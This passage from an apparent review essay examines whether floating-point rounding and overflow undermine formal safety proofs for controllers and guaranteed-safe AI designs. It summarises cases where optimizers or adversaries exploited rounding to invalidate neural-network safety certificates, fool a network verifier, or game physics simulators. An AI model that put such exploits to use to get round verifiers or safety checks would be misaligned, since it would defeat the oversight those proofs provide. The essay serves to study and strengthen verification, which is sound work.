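A proof about the code can include the controller's rounding. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) first verifies a control program as if its arithmetic were exact, then adds error terms and verifies it again. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) searches for a controller that is safe despite finite precision, instead of checking a finished one.

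*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) verifies a program for Markov decision processes, which model choices with random outcomes. The paper proves the algorithm correct using real numbers, but the program uses floating-point numbers and rounds in the direction that keeps its bounds valid. The program is competitive with unverified floating-point programs, unlike earlier verified versions, which used unlimited precision.

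Such proofs can take months, even for short programs. *Trusting Computations* (2012) reports several months of work and more than 16,000 lines of proof, including a proof that nothing overflows, for a wave simulation of a few tens of lines. Exact analysis is also hard in theory. *Model Checking Linear Dynamical Systems under Floating-point Rounding* (2022) cites a result about systems that repeatedly multiply by a matrix and round to a fixed number of decimals. For one class of these systems, deciding whether the system ever reaches a given state is PSPACE-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

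*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a program that allocates a limited budget to statistical tests and must meet four conditions. Three concern which functions run and what data they may see, so they hold in any number format. The fourth requires that the budget never fall below zero. A proof over the real numbers does not guarantee this, because rounded shares of the budget could add up to slightly more than the whole. The paper therefore verifies the fourth condition separately in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for formal proofs.

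### Arithmetic in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of this kind for much more powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

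The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should overestimate the range of effects rather than leave any out. The definition doesn't mention number formats or rounding, but it applies to the AI agent together with its hardware and software, so a harmful action caused by an overflow would count as an effect of the system. However, the guarantee covers that action only if someone includes the overflow in the model.

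The British research agency ARIA funds work on this approach. Its *Funded projects* lists mathematical languages that can "soundly over approximate" many kinds of systems as a goal for its theory teams. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, sets out what these languages and their proofs should cover but includes no requirement about rounding or number formats. It describes a neural network as "a continuous function" that the languages can already represent. That description fits the usual real-number model, but the output of a floating-point network changes in small jumps, and Murray altered networks so that some of those jumps were large enough to invalidate safety certificates.

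These plans could still account for arithmetic in several places. Ammann wants outsiders to have good reason to trust that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question", and it might not if the system uses different arithmetic from the proof. Her examples include code verified against hardware models, and controllers with a run-time monitor and a backup, much like VeriPhy. A world model could also represent rounding as a bounded disturbance, as Teuber and colleagues do, but it would still need a separate proof that nothing overflows.

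### Is rounding error too small to matter?

Modelling error is usually much larger than rounding error. No robot has a perfect sensor, and no equation describes a tyre exactly. If a proof already allows for centimetres of uncertainty, a rounding error of a micrometre makes little difference. Several of the examples support this objection:

| Example | Modelling or measurement error | Numerical error | Ratio |
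|---|---|---|---|
| Block on a spring | 0.0306, from the time step | 0.00014, from rounding | about 220 |
| VeriPhy's robot | 3 cm, from the sensor | 1 micrometre, the step for storing distance | 30,000 |
| Teuber and colleagues' robot | 0.25, the permitted speed error | 5.37 × 10⁻⁶, from rounding | about 47,000 |
| Planned path of a car | 0.002, in the measured position | 3 × 10⁻¹¹, JuliaReach's tolerance | about 70 million |

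The gap is large in every case, although the errors are not all of the same kind and the last row uses a solver setting instead of a measured rounding error.

An optimizer does not pick typical inputs. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, checks based on real numbers can hide a fault until "a numerically-aware adversary exploits it". Its example is softsign, x/(1 + |x|), a function used in neural networks. In exact arithmetic, softsign never decreases as x grows, but in float32 it sometimes does, so a proof that assumes it never decreases can fail for the program. Jia and Rinard's attack on a network verifier is stronger evidence, because it needed only ordinary rounding once they had found images with almost no margin.

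Other successful exploits, such as Feldt's brake programs and Zombori's hidden branch, did not depend on small errors, so the ratios in the table do not apply to them.

However, an optimizer also selects inputs where the physical model is wrong, as with Sims's creatures and Cheney's soft robots, and these exploits are more common than numerical ones. No published case shows an optimizer defeating a controller through ordinary rounding when a proof had left a margin for it. The evidence therefore supports the objection when the proof leaves room for realistic sensor errors and the program cannot overflow. It supports the reply when the margin is close to zero, or when an overflow or a NaN is possible. The car's stopping distance, for example, was wrong by 429 metres, so a margin of a few centimetres for sensor error would not have been enough.
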